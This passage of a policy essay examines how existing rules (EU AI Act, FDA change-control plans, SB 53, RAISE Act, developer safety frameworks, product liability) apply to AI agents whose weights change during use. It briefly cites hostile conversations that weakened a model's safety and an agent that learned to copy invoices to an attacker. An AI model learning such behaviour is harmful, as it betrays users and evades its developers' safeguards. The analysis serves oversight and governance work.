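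If the original developer runs the updates, however, the guidelines count all the developer's later work on the model as part of the same model, however little compute it uses. If Alibaba offered TMEM as a service, it would have to keep Qwen3-4B's documentation up to date. For a model with systemic risk, the developer would also have to keep assessing risks throughout the model's life, including any from memory writes. If a customer's text drives updates on the developer's servers, control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified the model, which would favor treating the developer as the modifier.

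The compute test is meant to detect large changes in what a model can do, but a small update can have a large effect on safety, as the hostile conversations in Feng's study showed. The Commission could still find that a small update had significantly changed a model, because the test is only an indicator and the guidelines aren't binding. But a lower threshold would do little to reduce the risks from a model like Qwen3-4B. The company modifying it would have to document the change and the new training data, but the duty to evaluate and reduce risks applies only to models with systemic risk.

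### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves future changes to medical devices. Congress gave it this power in 2022, and the FDA published detailed guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the new version
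- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application, as long as the manufacturer follows the protocol. For example, the plan for a program that looks for skin cancer might cover retraining on pictures from new cameras and allow a release only if the new version still detects at least 90 percent of cancers (an invented figure). A change outside the plan would generally need a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

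A similar plan for an agent's memory writes would have to specify:

- which weights may change, by what training procedure, how often, and when the software resets them
- what the agent may learn, for instance facts about the current task but not permissions or ways around a security check
- tests on complete episodes, including hostile ones, with limits on unsafe actions after one write, five writes and so on
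- a check of each question-answer pair against its source before the software deletes the history
- what happens if a check fails, including another form of memory so that the agent can finish its task
- which records the provider keeps, and which changes to the prompt, tools or base model require a new approval

The plan could also include a proven limit on the weights, such as the one from Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, who suggest that regulators could accept such proofs as evidence of safety. If the model had to meet several requirements, such as refusing harmful requests and treating applicants fairly, the weights would have to stay within the limits for all of them. Each added requirement can restrict learning further.

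A skin cancer program has a narrow purpose, and its manufacturer can test each version before doctors use it. TMEM's new weights take effect immediately after a write, so the plan would depend mainly on tests of the update process. This could work for an agent that only screens job applicants. Deciding in advance which changes are acceptable is much harder for a general assistant. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment to use as a baseline.

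Record-keeping can conflict with a request for deletion, as when a client asks a service to forget that they refuse Fridays. The AI Act requires companies that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. EU data protection law gives people a right to erasure, except for data that a company must keep by law. A high-risk service therefore has an argument for keeping the log entry for the required period. The launch-planning agent probably isn't high-risk, so its operator would need another reason, such as needing the entry for a legal claim. It is unclear how a court would treat an adapter trained on the deleted fact.

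### State laws and company policies

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning. Qwen3-4B was trained with less than a hundredth of that. Developers of covered models must publish a report by the time they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. These developers therefore initially decide whether a run-time update qualifies, unless it clearly does.

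New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's law. Both require developers to report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. This duty can apply whether the model learned the harmful behaviour before or after release. But California's definition of an incident concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it wouldn't cover an agent that had learned to copy invoices to an attacker. Neither law appears to have a specific rule for weights that change during use.

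The leading developers' safety policies have covered later changes to a model in different ways. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, since replaced, required a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covered incremental updates that brought unexpectedly large gains in capability, as well as major changes in how a model is deployed, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework required a further risk assessment if a later version had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better.

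These rules mainly concern increases in capability, so most of them wouldn't require a new assessment if an update weakened a refusal without making the model more capable. OpenAI's rule on deployment changes is broader and could cover the decision to switch on run-time learning, but it doesn't mention a separate review of each update. None of these rules specifically addresses an agent that changes its own weights during a task.

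### Are new rules needed?

In *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI argue that rules based on models and training compute are becoming less effective. In one of their examples, another version of Qwen3-4B performed about as well as larger reasoning models, including a version of OpenAI's o3-mini, by generating several answers and combining them repeatedly. This gain came from extra computation during use, without any change to the weights, so a rule based on training compute wouldn't detect it.

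The paper considers the objection that the base model still limits what later improvements can achieve. Results for run-time adapters support this so far. For instance, aTTT's gains on household tasks were small. The paper replies that even if the best systems don't improve, more people gain access to dangerous capabilities when weaker models catch up. Run-time adapters don't yet provide much evidence for that concern. The stronger reason to regulate them is that they can change a model's behaviour without making it much more capable.

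In an October 2026 opinion column in Mint, a lawyer at the Indian firm Trilegal proposes that developers be required to build safeguards that survive continual learning. Once they have, the companies that use the models would be strictly liable for any harm, even if they had taken precautions. He compares a developer to an electricity company, whose responsibility ends at the customer's meter.

This would give companies a strong reason to be careful about what their agents learn. But the developer may choose the update procedure and run it on its own servers, where the customer can't inspect the weights. If the agent then causes harm, it may be hard to tell whether the customer's data or the developer's procedure caused it. The column also warns about small models, but its example is weak. A one-billion-weight model went from solving none of a set of puzzles to solving over 70 percent, but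 Zweiger's team had selected those puzzles because the model could solve them with the right training.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects it. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that appears later if software updates under its control caused it.

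There is a reasonable case that such existing duties are enough for now. The paper on non-model gains acknowledges that companies building AI systems often have responsibilities under product liability, data protection and consumer law, and under sector-specific rules. Under the AI Act, companies that use high-risk systems will have to monitor them, and providers will have to collect information about how the systems perform after sale. The paper also discusses the objection that new forms of oversight could be premature and create a confusing patchwork. No large developer seems to sell an assistant that updates its own weights, so detailed rules would have to cover products that don't exist yet.

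Monitoring and liability both depend on finding out what went wrong, which is hard once the adapter is gone. Regulators could address this without a new compute threshold by requiring providers to keep the update text and the adapter for as long as they keep their other logs.
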